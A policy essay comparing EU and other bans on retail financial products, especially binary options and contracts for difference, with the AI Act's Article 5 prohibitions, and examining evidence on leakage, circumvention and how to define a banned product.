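# Bans on AI Products and What the Record of Banned Retail Derivatives Shows About Making Them Last

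## What a product ban is, in finance and in AI law

A product ban is a rule that forbids selling or using a whole category of product, however careful the seller and however well informed the buyer. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, banned the sale to the general public of binary options, a type of very short-term bet on prices. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and Article 5 prohibits certain AI practices outright. The list in Article 5 has had ten entries since 2 December 2026.

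Comparing bans on financial products with bans on AI systems requires care. A binary option is defined entirely by its terms, so changing the payout changes the product, whereas the same AI photo editor can undress a stranger in one picture and brighten a holiday sky in the next. Still, financial regulators faced the same basic problem of describing something harmful well enough that sellers can't get around the description, and they have had eight years to see the results. The oldest AI prohibitions have applied for less than two years, and the newest for a few days.

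### Bans, restrictions, licences and rules on conduct

Regulators have milder tools than a ban. A restriction leaves the product on sale under conditions, such as a cap on how much exposure a customer may take on for a given deposit. A licence requirement lets only approved firms sell the product. Firms could get approval to sell binary options in the EU before 2018, but this did little for their customers. When ESMA (2018) announced its measures, it reported that national regulators had found consistent losses on retail accounts.

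A ban on conduct forbids a practice but does not restrict the product itself. For example, the current version of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), the EU's main rulebook for trading, forbids brokers to take "payment for order flow", a fee from a third party for sending it small customers' orders (European Union, 2025). Those customers can still buy the same shares. Countries where the practice already existed could exempt their own firms from the ban until 30 June 2026.

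Bans and restrictions overlap. A rule that caps exposure at thirty times the deposit also bans the same product at thirty-one times. In practice, a restriction lets the firm sell the same customer a less risky version, while a ban leaves it nothing lawful to sell that customer in that category. A ban therefore gives the firm a much stronger reason to change the product, the customer or the country it operates from.

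### Binary options and contracts for difference

A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no outcome that pays a fixed sum or nothing. The customer might bet, for instance, that the euro will stand higher against the dollar five minutes from now. Suppose the stake is 100 euros. A customer who turns out to be right gets the stake back plus 80 euros, and a customer who turns out to be wrong loses the 100. If the odds are even, the average result of one trade is

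0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10 euros.

To break even, the customer would have to predict the price movement correctly 100 times out of 180, or about 56% of the time, but over five minutes that movement is close to a coin toss.

In this example, half of all first-time customers win and the average loss is 10 euros a trade, but the losses add up with repetition. The chance of being ahead is about 38% after 10 trades and about 14% after 100, by which point the average customer is down 1,000 euros. A hundred five-minute bets placed back to back take a little over eight hours. ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) makes the same point, saying that the product has a "structural expected negative return" and that people who trade more therefore become more likely to lose overall.

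ESMA also objected that the seller usually takes the other side of the bet, so the seller gains when the customer loses. Because the payout depends on the price at a single instant, a dishonest seller can change the result with a tiny adjustment. ESMA warned that sellers might manipulate the price at expiry, or extend the contract by seconds or even milliseconds, to avoid paying out. ESMA saw little legitimate use for the product either. An ordinary option can limit an investor's loss on shares they already own, because it pays more the further the price falls. A binary option's payout is fixed, so it does this badly, and one that expires within minutes hardly does it at all. ESMA compared binary options to fixed-odds betting and warned that they could attract compulsive gamblers.

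A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in an asset's price, so a customer can gain or lose from the price of a share or currency without owning it. The customer puts down a deposit, called the margin, and gets exposure to a much larger sum. At 30:1 leverage, a margin of 1,000 euros gives exposure to 30,000 euros of currency. A rise of 1% earns the customer 300 euros, a fall of 1% costs 300, and a fall of about 3.3% uses up the whole margin. Some firms offered retail customers as much as 500:1, at which a fall of 0.2% is enough to do this. If the price jumped, the firm might be unable to close the contract in time, and the customer could lose more than the margin and owe the firm the rest.

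The evidence that ordinary people lost money on CFDs was strong. Studies by national regulators in several EU countries, collected by ESMA, found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money, with average losses per client of 1,600 to 29,000 euros. ESMA's announcement gave no comparable range for binary options, and the argument for banning them relied more on how the product works than on how many people lost money.

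Firms also sold the two products in much the same way, on electronic platforms and without advice, and used bonuses and gifts to attract customers. For CFDs, ESMA mentioned holidays, cars and electronic goods. EU law required firms to check whether such a product was appropriate for the customer, but a firm that concluded it was not could simply warn the customer and let the trade go ahead. It could do the same if the customer had told it nothing about their knowledge or experience.

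### The EU's power of product intervention

Product intervention is a financial regulator's power to prohibit or restrict a product, a product feature or a sales practice without a new law. In the EU the power dates from 3 January 2018, when MiFIR began to apply. ESMA can use it on financial instruments across the Union, and each country's regulator, which EU law calls the national competent authority, can use it within its territory. The European Banking Authority has the same power over structured deposits, bank deposits whose return depends on something like a share index. The EU's insurance regulator has a similar one for certain insurance products.

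MiFIR lets ESMA prohibit or restrict the marketing, distribution or sale of an instrument, or a type of financial activity, only where all of these conditions hold:

- The measure addresses a significant concern about investor protection, or a threat to the orderly working of markets or to the stability of the financial system.
- The EU rules that already apply to the product do not address the threat.
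- National authorities have not acted, or what they have done does not adequately address the threat.

ESMA must also ensure that its measure does not harm markets and investors out of proportion to its benefits, or encourage firms to exploit differences between countries' rules. To judge whether a concern is significant, it considers, among other things, how complex the product is for the type of client who buys it, how new it is, how much of it is issued and how much leverage it provides. Leverage is the ratio of exposure to deposit, as in the 30:1 above.

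National authorities must meet a similar test, with some additions. Before banning a product, they must find that better supervision or enforcement of existing rules would not solve the problem more effectively. They must also consult regulators in other countries that the ban would significantly affect, and they may not discriminate against firms from elsewhere in the EU. They normally give a month's notice. ESMA then publishes an opinion on whether the ban is justified and proportionate, and an authority that goes against the opinion must immediately publish its reasons.

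These conditions do not require a regulator to show that a seller broke a rule, because the power exists for products that are lawful but harmful. Under MiFIR, ESMA and the national authorities can also use it as a precaution, before anyone has sold the product. National measures apply "in or from" the country concerned, so an authority can stop its own firms from selling abroad and foreign firms from selling to its residents.

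ESMA used the power within months of getting it. In January 2018 it asked for evidence on binary options and CFDs and received almost 18,500 responses from brokers, exchanges, consumer representatives and individuals. Its board agreed on measures on 23 March and formally adopted them on 22 May.

ESMA (2018) banned the marketing, distribution and sale of binary options to retail clients, meaning customers with full legal protection, from 2 July 2018. The decision states the prohibition in one line and then defines the product. A second article forbids anyone to take part, knowingly and intentionally, in activities whose object or effect is to get round the ban.

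CFDs stayed on sale, but from 1 August 2018 firms could offer them to retail clients only on five conditions, with an identical clause against circumvention. Firms had to demand a minimum margin, from 3.33% of the position for major currency pairs to 50% for cryptocurrencies, which limited leverage to between 30:1 and 2:1. They had to start closing a client's positions once the funds in the account fell below half of the required margin, which in the example above happens after a price fall of about 1.7%. Clients could not lose more than the money in their CFD accounts. Firms could no longer offer bonuses or gifts. Each firm's advertising had to state what percentage of its own retail accounts had lost money over the previous twelve months.

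ESMA banned binary options but only restricted CFDs, on the grounds that a milder measure would not have dealt with the problems of binary options. This reasoning has some merit. Much of the harm from a CFD grows with leverage, which a regulator can limit. A five-minute binary option has no comparable feature to limit. A regulator could insist on a fair payout of 100 euros on a stake of 100, but then the seller would earn nothing on average from an honest trade, and any fee it charged instead would make the buyer's average return negative again.

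The distinction is not entirely clean, though. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), adopted that September to renew the ban, exempted binary options that run for at least 90 days, have an approved prospectus, and come from a seller that neither bears market risk on them nor profits beyond disclosed fees. The German regulator had received no complaints about one product of this kind. The harm therefore came from combining the yes-or-no payout with very short terms and a seller who was betting against the client, rather than from the payout itself.

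ESMA's measures were temporary. According to its advice to the European Commission (ESMA, 2020), nearly all national authorities had by then adopted their own measures to replace them, and the EU generally no longer had an authorised market in binary options for retail clients.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

In AI law, no regulator took the decision. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the prohibitions into legislation. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI policy around the world. Article 5 was the first part of the Act with real force for companies. Eight prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025:

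1. Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm.
2. Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of result.
3. Social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did.
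4. Predicting that a particular person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone.
5. Building face recognition databases by scraping images in bulk from the internet or from security cameras.
6. Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce things such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.
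8. Identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, for example with live facial recognition, outside a few narrow exceptions.

The remaining two came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, and have applied since 2 December 2026:

9. Generating or altering realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent.
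10. Generating or altering child sexual abuse material.

The Act calls these prohibited practices, a term that reflects a difference from the ban on binary options. Most entries forbid supplying or using a kind of AI system that does a certain thing or serves a certain purpose, so they are partly product bans and partly bans on conduct. The rule on live biometric identification is the closest to a conduct ban because it prohibits only the use.

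Article 5 mainly binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that sells software to read the moods of call-centre staff from their voices breaks the law as a provider, and a firm that runs the software on its employees breaks it as a deployer. The two newest prohibitions have separate tests for providers and deployers, so a company may lawfully sell a general image generator even though a customer who uses it to make sexual images of a colleague breaks the ban.

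Assessments and documentation generally do not make a prohibited practice lawful, as *Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to Article 5, explains. The guide says the same of consent, but that is wrong for intimate images, because that ban applies only when the depicted person has not agreed.

Breaking a ban carries the highest maximum fine in the Act. The penalty clause, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with 10 billion in sales risks a fine of up to 700 million. The 2026 amendments lowered the cap on fines for lesser breaches by mid-sized companies but did not change the cap for prohibited practices. The chapter on fines began to apply on 2 August 2025, six months after the first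 eight bans. National authorities do most of the enforcing, while the Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

The Act's counterpart to the limits on CFDs is its class of high-risk systems, which it allows on conditions such as requirements on data quality and technical documentation. Emotion recognition can be banned or high-risk, depending on its use. An employer may not use it to read the moods of staff, but a shop that used it to read the moods of customers would be using a high-risk system. The conditions for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027.

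### Four routes out of a ban

A seller whose product is banned can respond in a few ways, and ESMA noticed firms moving towards some of them within three months of banning binary options. The seller can relabel the product, offering the same function under another name, legal form or stated purpose that the ban does not cover. It can turn to customers or uses that the ban leaves out, for instance by encouraging retail clients to apply for treatment as professional clients, who give up much of their legal protection and can then buy the product again. It can relocate and serve the same customers from a country where the ban does not apply or nobody can enforce it. Or it can sell those customers a lawful substitute that meets the same demand, such as a CFD account for someone who used to bet on five-minute price movements.

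## What it means for a ban to hold

Someone who asks whether a ban on binary options worked could mean any of four things: whether licensed firms stopped selling them, whether people trade them less, whether customers lose less money, or whether those customers are better off once you count what they did instead. The answers can differ. Every licensed firm might leave the market while its customers keep trading on unlicensed websites. Trading might fall by half and total losses still rise if the remaining trades are with sellers who refuse to pay out.

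Most of the published evidence is about licensed firms, because a regulator can require each broker to report how many clients it has and how much they lost. After a ban, those brokers have nothing to report, and the remaining sellers are the ones who ignore regulators. With AI products, regulators will usually lack such figures even before a ban, because no one records the harm to people manipulated by a chatbot or workers whose moods a camera guessed at, the way brokers record each account's losses.

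### What happened in the EU after 2018

There is good evidence that licensed sellers in the EU largely complied with the ban. By the time ESMA advised the Commission in 2020, national regulators had authorised no new firms to offer binary options to retail clients and had found only a few breaches. But ESMA learned this by surveying those regulators, who mainly see the firms they supervise. The lack of an authorised market is therefore only weak evidence that Europeans had stopped trading binary options.

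The surveys reported more about CFDs, which ESMA had restricted but not banned. Compared with the same period a year earlier, retail clients had fewer accounts, traded less and kept less money in their accounts. Their average costs were significantly lower. Firms automatically closed positions less often, and fewer accounts fell below zero. The share of accounts in profit barely changed.

That last result is roughly what a limit on leverage should produce, though it may look like a failure. Suppose two customers each put up a margin of 1,000 euros and pay the seller 0.01% of the position on every trade. At 100:1 leverage, the position is 100,000 euros and each trade costs 10 euros. At 30:1, the position is 30,000 euros and each trade costs 3 euros. If both customers guess no better than chance and trade 50 times a year, the one at 100:1 loses 500 euros on average and the one at 30:1 loses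 150. Both are still more likely to lose money than to make it. The share of profitable accounts doesn't reflect how much the losers lost, so it is a poor measure of whether the limits helped.

A bigger weakness is that ESMA compared one year with the year before, without a control group of unaffected traders. Cryptocurrency prices soared in late 2017 and fell through 2018, so some customers would probably have lost interest anyway. ESMA's figures can't separate that loss of interest from the effect of the rules.

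ESMA also asked the public for evidence in September 2019 and received ten responses, compared with almost 18,500 before it acted in 2018. Eight came from firms or industry associations, one from a retail client who wanted the binary options ban reversed, and one from ESMA's advisory group of stakeholders. Some respondents reported that CFD clients were trading more with unregulated or non-EU firms, moving to other leveraged products, or asking for professional status. For binary options, ESMA noted that the number of new professional clients was small compared with the number of retail clients before the ban. It gave no figure for trading with firms outside the EU, so readers can't tell from its advice how much of the lost business had moved there.

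### The British forecast

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made its own ban on binary options permanent from 2 April 2019 and forecast that this could save retail customers up to £17 million a year. ESMA's ban already applied in the UK, so no licensed firm was selling the product when the FCA's ban began. In its *Regulator Assessment* (2019), the FCA based the forecast on the four UK firms that had sold binary options before ESMA acted. It surveyed the firms about their clients' losses, assumed that they would start selling again if ESMA's ban lapsed, and treated the revenue they would lose as equal to the money their customers would save.

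The method works only if customers stop buying. If somebody who would have lost £500 to one of those four firms loses it to an unlicensed website instead, the firm loses the revenue and the customer saves nothing. In *Product intervention measures for retail binary options*, the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks such estimates for the government, accepted the calculation of costs to business but advised the FCA to discuss customers who might go on buying from firms outside both bans. It didn't ask for a figure, and the FCA's forecast doesn't include one.

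The RPC's summary puts both the ban's value to business and its overall value at minus £128.8 million. The overall figure therefore includes the firms' lost revenue but leaves out the matching gain to customers, which makes a policy that mostly transfers money from sellers back to buyers look like a pure loss.

Substitutes also matter. The FCA forecast that its parallel limits on CFDs would cut customers' losses by £267.4 million to £450.7 million a year, 16 to 27 times the saving from banning binary options. A customer who swapped binary options for CFDs moved into a market where people lost far more in total, although the new limits made it less dangerous.

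### Australia's before and after

Australia has better data, and its record shows how easily a ban could be given too much credit. In *Product intervention* (2021), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, set out its case for banning binary options. In 2018, five licensed firms carried out about 140 million binary option trades with retail clients in Australia and abroad. They took A$490 million in gross trading revenue, which ASIC used as its estimate of clients' losses.

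In April 2019 ASIC warned licensed firms against serving clients without authorisation in countries that had restricted such products, including Japan and countries in Europe. Some firms dropped those clients. The number of retail clients fell by about 96%, from over 280,000 to under 12,000, and more than 95% of those who remained lived in Australia. This drop came two years before the ban took effect on 3 May 2021.

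Most of the fall in losses from A$490 million in 2018 to zero in 2022 had nothing to do with the ban. ASIC avoided crediting the ban with all of it by basing its forecast on Australian residents, whose net losses it put at A$6.7 million or more in the year to November 2019, about a seventieth of the 2018 figure. It expected the ban to save them at least A$10 million over its initial 18 months.

ASIC (2022) later evaluated the ban by comparing the 13 months before it with the 8 months after, using data from five licensed issuers. It also received three public submissions, from a CFD issuer that used to sell binary options, a consumer group and a law association. Before the ban, 74% to 77% of active retail clients lost money. Clients' losses totalled A$15.7 million and their profits A$1.7 million, a net loss of A$14 million. After the ban, retail clients lost nothing with licensed issuers.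 ASIC (2022) called the ban "fully effective" in stopping such losses in Australia and extended it to October 2031.

The zero is real, but it follows almost automatically from the ban, because licensed issuers may no longer deal with retail clients. Retail losses would appear only if an issuer broke the law and also reported it. The evaluation confirms that licensed firms complied and shows how much money was at stake, but it doesn't show where the clients went. Its figure for wholesale clients, the larger or more experienced customers whom the ban leaves out, is more informative about the product itself. According to ASIC (2022), 68% of them also lost money. That is slightly better than the result for retail clients, but it hardly suggests that the product suits experienced customers.

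### A study with a comparison group

The best-designed evidence concerns a restriction rather than a ban. In October 2010 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50:1 on major currency pairs and 20:1 on others. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared US traders with European traders, whose regulators set no such cap at the time. The data covered 1,193 US and 1,479 European traders over the twelve months around the change. They came from a social network that copied members' trading records from their brokers, so traders couldn't hide bad months.

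The method subtracts the change in Europe from the change in the US:

effect = (US after − US before) − (Europe after − Europe before).

In the US, the average portfolio lost 17% a month before the cap and 10% after it. In Europe, the monthly loss went from 15% to 12%. Losses fell by about 7 points in the US and about 3 in Europe. The difference, 5 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is the estimated effect of the cap. Comparing only US traders before and after the cap would have overstated its effect.

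The cap helped the heaviest users of leverage most. Before it, the fifth of US traders with the highest leverage lost 44% of their money in an average month, while the fifth with the lowest lost 3%. Relative to the Europeans, the cap reduced the high-leverage group's losses by 18 percentage points, or about 40%. Trading volume fell by 23%.

Most of the gain came from trading less and so paying less to the broker. Assuming brokers charged 0.02% per trade, trading costs made up about 60% of the high-leverage traders' losses. In *Doing Less with More*, Heimer and Imas found that lower leverage also helped retail currency traders because those with less of it were more willing to close losing positions. They reproduced the result in a laboratory market.

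In January 2010 the US regulator announced that it wanted to limit leverage to 10:1. Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year peak, so traders had evidently heard, but neither volume nor returns changed significantly until the cap took effect. ASIC's warning, by contrast, led to the Australian firms losing their foreign clients. It went to firms that needed ASIC's licence to operate, while the American announcement told customers that something they liked was risky.

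The study leaves the question of net harm open. A trader who gave up currencies for some other gamble would drop out of the data, and the median trader appears for only four months. The effect on volume shrank from February 2011, although it stayed negative, and a twelve-month window is too short to show whether it faded further. Heimer and Simsek note that US traders would have found it hard to move to a European account, because brokers checked passports and required a domestic bank account. US customers could also still trade at 50:1 under the cap. A ban would remove that option, so leakage could well be higher after a ban.

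### The onion ban

Few product bans have lasted as long as the US Onion Futures Act. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and onion futures traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange from 1942. Growers blamed speculators for unstable prices. According to Financial History (2021), the National Onion Association endorsed a ban in December 1955, the congressman and future president Gerald Ford sponsored the bill, and President Eisenhower signed it on 28 August 1958. The ban still stands 68 years later. Kalshi, a company whose users bet on future events, paid for a demonstration against it, according to *Student Group, Sponsored by Kalshi, Protests Onion Futures Act* (Buntin, 2026). The same law forbids futures on cinema box-office sales, one of the few limits on what Kalshi can offer.

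The ban on onion futures has held in the sense that no licensed exchange sells them. It was probably easy to maintain. The contracts traded on an exchange in Chicago, within Congress's reach, and sellers couldn't disguise them as another product because buyers needed a contract tied to the price of onions. For decades, hardly anyone outside the trade had much reason to fight for repeal.

Economists have had something close to a natural experiment for judging whether the ban on onion futures did any good. The onion market had no futures in the 1930s, active futures after the Second World War and none again from 1959. Aaron Johnson compared the three periods in *Effects of Futures Trading on Price Performance in the Cash Onion Market*, a 1973 study for the US Department of Agriculture. Prices seemed to behave better in the years with futures than in the 1930s, but they got neither worse nor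 better after the ban. That counts against both the view that futures had steadied prices and the growers' case for the ban.

Johnson found no significant shift over the whole period once 1931, an unusual year, and 1958, when the ban came in, were excluded. Jesse, in *Trading in Onion Futures*, likewise detected no difference in prices before, during and after futures trading.

Other economists disagree. Holbrook Working and Roger Gray both concluded around 1960 that the futures market had evened out prices over the storage season. Knowledge Problem's *Onions, Oil, Speculators, Congress*, a blog post sceptical of curbs on energy speculation, relies on their work to argue that the ban failed. Johnson extended both analyses to later years and found that, apart from 1958, the seasonal pattern did not change after the ban.

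These studies can show whether the price of onions became steadier, which is what the growers wanted. They can't show much about why, because they cover one ban in one market and a world war separated the first two periods. They also contain nothing on the people who had been trading the contracts, so they can't show whether any speculators lost less money or just lost it trading potato contracts instead. The safest conclusion is that a ban can last for generations without any visible benefit, and that how long it lasts is a bad guide to whether it was worth having.

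### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share of the banned activity that continues by any route. How much a ban can tolerate depends on how bad the remaining sellers are. Suppose a ban stops all licensed trading in a product that did 100 units of harm a year. A share *s* of the trading moves to sellers outside the ban, who do *m* times as much harm per trade, and the rest stops. Harm after the ban is then

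100 × *s* × *m*,

which is below 100 only if *s* × *m* is less than 1. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share that moves (*s*) | Relative harm per trade (*m*) | Fall in trading | Harm after the ban (100 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 80% | 20 |
| 20% | 3 | 80% | 60 |
| 20% | 6 | 80% | 120 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% | 75 |
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 150 |

In the third row, trading falls by four fifths and every licensed seller leaves, yet customers as a group end up worse off.

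Lawful substitutes add to the total in the same way. If a further share *u* of the trading moves to a substitute that does *k* times as much harm, the condition becomes *s* × *m* + *u* × *k* < 1. Suppose 10% of trading goes to outside sellers who are three times as harmful and 50% goes to CFDs. If CFDs do 0.8 times the harm, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so harm falls by 30%. If they do 1.4 times the harm, the total is 1 and harm does not fall. This is one reason it made sense for ESMA to limit CFDs at almost the same time as it banned binary options.

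The share *s* should include only trading that moves to unlicensed sellers because of the ban. People who already used those sellers cancel out because they are counted both with and without the ban. If the ban leads some of them to stop, *s* falls.

Australian figures give a rough idea of how large *m* can get when the outside seller is a fraud. Retail clients lost A$14 million in the 13 months before the ban, an average of about A$1,200 across roughly 12,000 clients. The Australian consumer regulator put the average loss to binary option scams in 2017 at A$43,000, about 37 times as much. At that multiple, the ban would break even if 1 in 37 clients, or around 325 people, fell for a scam because of it. The multiple is probably too high, because people are more likely to report a big loss than a small one. But even at a multiple of 10, the ban would break even if only a tenth of clients did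 so.

Some AI bans should need a smaller fall in use to reduce harm. A fake intimate image harms the person it depicts about as much whether it comes from a well-known app or an obscure foreign site. For that harm *m* is close to 1, so nearly any fall in use reduces it. The exception is a site with fewer safeguards than the app it replaces, such as one that also accepts pictures of children.

### Do bans drive customers to worse sellers?

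Three respondents told ASIC that Australians would take their business to unregulated firms abroad if the ban went ahead. ASIC conceded that customers face extra risks with such firms and that its warnings about them might not work, since people often ignore sellers' risk warnings too. It promised to watch for unlicensed dealing and pointed to newly strengthened penalties. The FCA published a list of unauthorised binary options sellers, many of which claimed to be in the UK, and said it believed most of their addresses were false. Losses to these sellers can also be worse because their customers can't take a complaint to the UK's financial ombudsman or claim from its compensation scheme.

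The usual reply is that a ban makes fraud easier to spot, because customers no longer have to work out which sellers are honest. The FCA expected that its ban might reduce fraud for this reason, and ASIC hoped that publicity about its own ban would too. These were predictions, but it is more certain that fraudulent sellers can operate without a ban, since the A$43,000 average dates from four years before Australia's.

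I think a better reply lies in how these firms found their customers. At one Australian firm the median client stayed for 125 days. Such a business has to replace its customers several times a year, and the FCA described firms recruiting them aggressively through online advertising and social media. Existing clients may look for another seller when theirs closes, but most of them would have left within a few months anyway. A ban's effect on the people who would have joined next matters more, and they are unlikely to search offshore for five-minute currency bets they have never seen advertised. Heimer and Simsek found something similar for the US leverage cap, where the flow of new traders fell by more than the flow of traders leaving.

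The objection is right that some customers end up somewhere worse, but *s* is probably small as long as unlicensed sellers can't advertise freely. If they can, they take over the recruiting and the reply fails. No regulator has measured which of these happened. This is the largest gap in the case for the bans, and the RPC had pointed it out by June 2019.

### Should regulators go after bad firms instead?

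Two respondents told ESMA that certain providers had caused the problems, and that stricter requirements for those firms would have been more proportionate. The French regulator made a related argument to the FCA about binary options listed on an exchange and sold with a prospectus. The FCA's *Product intervention measures for retail binary options* (2019) records that the French regulator regarded a ban as a last resort and thought regulators should first use all their existing powers. Some retail customers suggested a list of trusted brokers.

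ESMA answered that high leverage and weak protection against debts were common across the whole CFD market. The FCA answered that the way sellers price binary options ensures that most retail clients lose, whoever the seller is. This seems right for short-term binary options, since even an honest seller can't make a profit at fair odds.

Australia also spent years trying warnings and enforcement instead of a ban. ASIC warned the public, reviewed mobile apps from unlicensed sellers and permanently banned two people from financial services after courts convicted them of running a binary options "boiler room", a high-pressure sales operation. In 2016–17 about 80% of clients lost money. At one licensed firm in the year to November 2019, 78% lost money and only 2.7% of Australian clients made a profit of A$500 or more. Enforcement can remove crooks, but clients of the remaining firms were still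 losing money at almost the same rate.

Four of the five licensed sellers supported the Australian ban, but their support is weaker evidence than it seems because they earned little from the product. For one of them, it made up 0.002% of turnover over six months. The firm with the largest market share, by contrast, sold only this product.

The objection is stronger for the listed products that the French regulator had in mind. The regulator had received few complaints about them, and ESMA had already exempted the ones that met its conditions. The FCA banned them even though no UK firm was selling them, partly to stop firms from designing products to avoid the rule. The ban was a precaution against possible future sellers, so the harm it prevented was hypothetical.

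Australian client numbers fell after April 2019, with a single warning from ASIC removing more than 268,000 clients and the ban removing fewer than 12,000. This does not settle the argument in favour of pursuing firms, because ASIC was warning them that they might be breaking the law in countries that had restricted the product. Without those restrictions, it would have had much less to warn them about.

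## Defining the banned product

ESMA's decision defined binary options in a few lines, and anyone with a contract could check it against that definition. ESMA could therefore ask national regulators whether firms had stopped selling the product. An AI system is harder to define because what it does depends on who uses it and what they ask for.

Two examples help test a definition. The first is a message reader, software that an employer buys to scan what staff type at work and flag anyone who seems angry. It does the same job as a camera that reads emotions in faces, but it uses text. The second is a general image generator with weak safeguards, sold for making adverts and illustrations. The company never mentions nudity, but a user who words the request carefully can use the generator to undress a stranger in a photo.

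### Four kinds of definition

Lawmakers can define a banned product by its name, by its technical features, by the purpose the seller states for it, or by its effects and capabilities.

A ban by name would forbid "binary options" or "nudify apps" without defining them further. Such a ban is easy to write and understand, but a seller can evade it by changing the product's name. The US ban on onion futures avoids this problem only because a futures contract on onions has to mention onions. A seller could rename the message reader "engagement analytics", and the weak generator never had a name that revealed what was wrong with it.

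A ban by technical features defines the product by how it is built or what it pays. Its great advantage is that sellers can check their product against it before launch, but it misses anything that does the same job by other means. A ban on software that infers emotions from the face or voice would miss the message reader. A ban on image models trained on nude photographs might stop the weak generator, but it would also stop tools for doctors and art students.

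A ban by purpose depends on what the seller offers the product for. It suits products with good and bad uses, because the holiday photo editor stays legal. The AI Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the seller produces most of the evidence. Such a ban does not cover the weak generator. It covers the message reader if the maker sells it to employers for tracking moods. If the maker sells it as a general text analysis tool, only the employer has a forbidden purpose.

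Lawmakers can define a banned product by its effect, meaning a certain kind of harm to people, or by its capability, meaning what it can do. Relabelling the product does little to help the seller avoid either kind of ban. Effects appear late, however, and someone has to prove what caused them. Testers can check capabilities before a sale, but most powerful general tools can do something seriously harmful if the user tries hard enough, so lawmakers need to add a limit, such as an exception for systems with adequate safeguards.

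The table applies an invented wording of each kind to the two examples.

| Wording of the ban | Message reader | Weak generator | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: "mood software", "nudify apps" | Escapes under a new name | Escapes | Very little |
| Features: "infers emotion from face or voice", "trained on nude photographs" | Escapes | Covered, along with some medical tools | Little, until designs change |
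| Purpose: "sold for tracking staff moods", "sold for undressing people" | Covered if the sales material mentions staff moods | Escapes | What the seller really intends |
| Effect or capability: "causes staff serious distress", "can undress people" | Covered if someone proves the distress | Covered | How much harm or ability is enough |

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call the trade-off in the last column rules versus standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty not to drive at an excessive speed is a standard. In his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator works out much of what a standard requires afterwards.

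Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and to apply. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense the more often a question comes up. Suppose that a precise definition costs 1.8 million euros more to draft than a vague one, because someone has to study the market and consult it. Suppose also that a firm unsure about its product spends 500 euros on legal advice under the precise definition and 5,000 under the vague one. The precise definition pays for itself after

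1,800,000 / (5,000 − 500) = 400

firms have had to ask. Brokers sold binary options to hundreds of thousands of people on very similar terms, which favours a rule. Manipulative AI systems may have little in common with each other, which favours a standard.

The calculation leaves out evasion. A clear line helps firms that want to obey the law, but it also helps those that want to sell something just outside the ban, and many sellers of banned products do. A standard is riskier for them. It is also riskier for honest firms, which may withdraw a harmless product when the fine can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

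Kaplow also pointed out that a rule need not be crude, because lawmakers can write as many details and exceptions into it as they like. These additions make the text longer and create more boundaries for sellers to test, and both happened to ESMA's ban within a few months.

### ESMA's definition of a binary option

ESMA (2018) defined a binary option almost entirely by its features. It is a derivative, meaning a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and it has to meet three conditions:

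- The parties settle it in cash, or one of them can choose to.
- It pays out only when it closes or expires.
- It pays a predetermined fixed amount or zero if the price meets some condition, and a predetermined fixed amount or zero if it does not.

The five-minute bet on the euro, which returns 180 euros or nothing on a stake of 100, easily fits the definition. The definition applies whatever the seller calls the product and whether or not it trades on an exchange.

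The same wording also covers products that had nothing to do with the scandal. A bank might sell a note for 1,000 euros that repays the 1,000 after two years, plus another 50 if a share index has risen. The payout is either 1,000 or 1,050 euros, both fixed in advance. If the note counts as a derivative, it is a binary option, even though the buyer gets back at least the full price.

Issuers of listed notes and certificates therefore had good reason to find the ban's scope unclear. ESMA's reasons for the ban included very short terms, sellers who bet against their clients and pushy marketing, but its definition of the banned product mentioned none of these. If an issuer had a two-year product and an approved prospectus, the definition would describe the product fairly exactly, though few of the reasons would apply. The word "derivative" added to the doubt, because issuers sell these products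 as securities and EU law counts some securities as derivatives.

The first renewal, in September 2018, dealt with this by adding two exclusions. One covers products on which the client cannot lose money, meaning that the lower of the two payouts at least equals everything the client paid, including commission and fees. The note above qualifies if the client pays exactly 1,000 euros in total. A bank fee of 5 euros would disqualify it, because the client would have paid 1,005 euros and could get back only 1,000.

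The other exclusion covers hedged products that have a prospectus and a term of at least 90 days. A product must meet all of these conditions, and each addresses one of ESMA's complaints. Hedging removes the seller's interest in seeing the client lose, and the prospectus gives the client written information about the product. The minimum term limits repetition, since a client could make only about four such bets back to back in a year.

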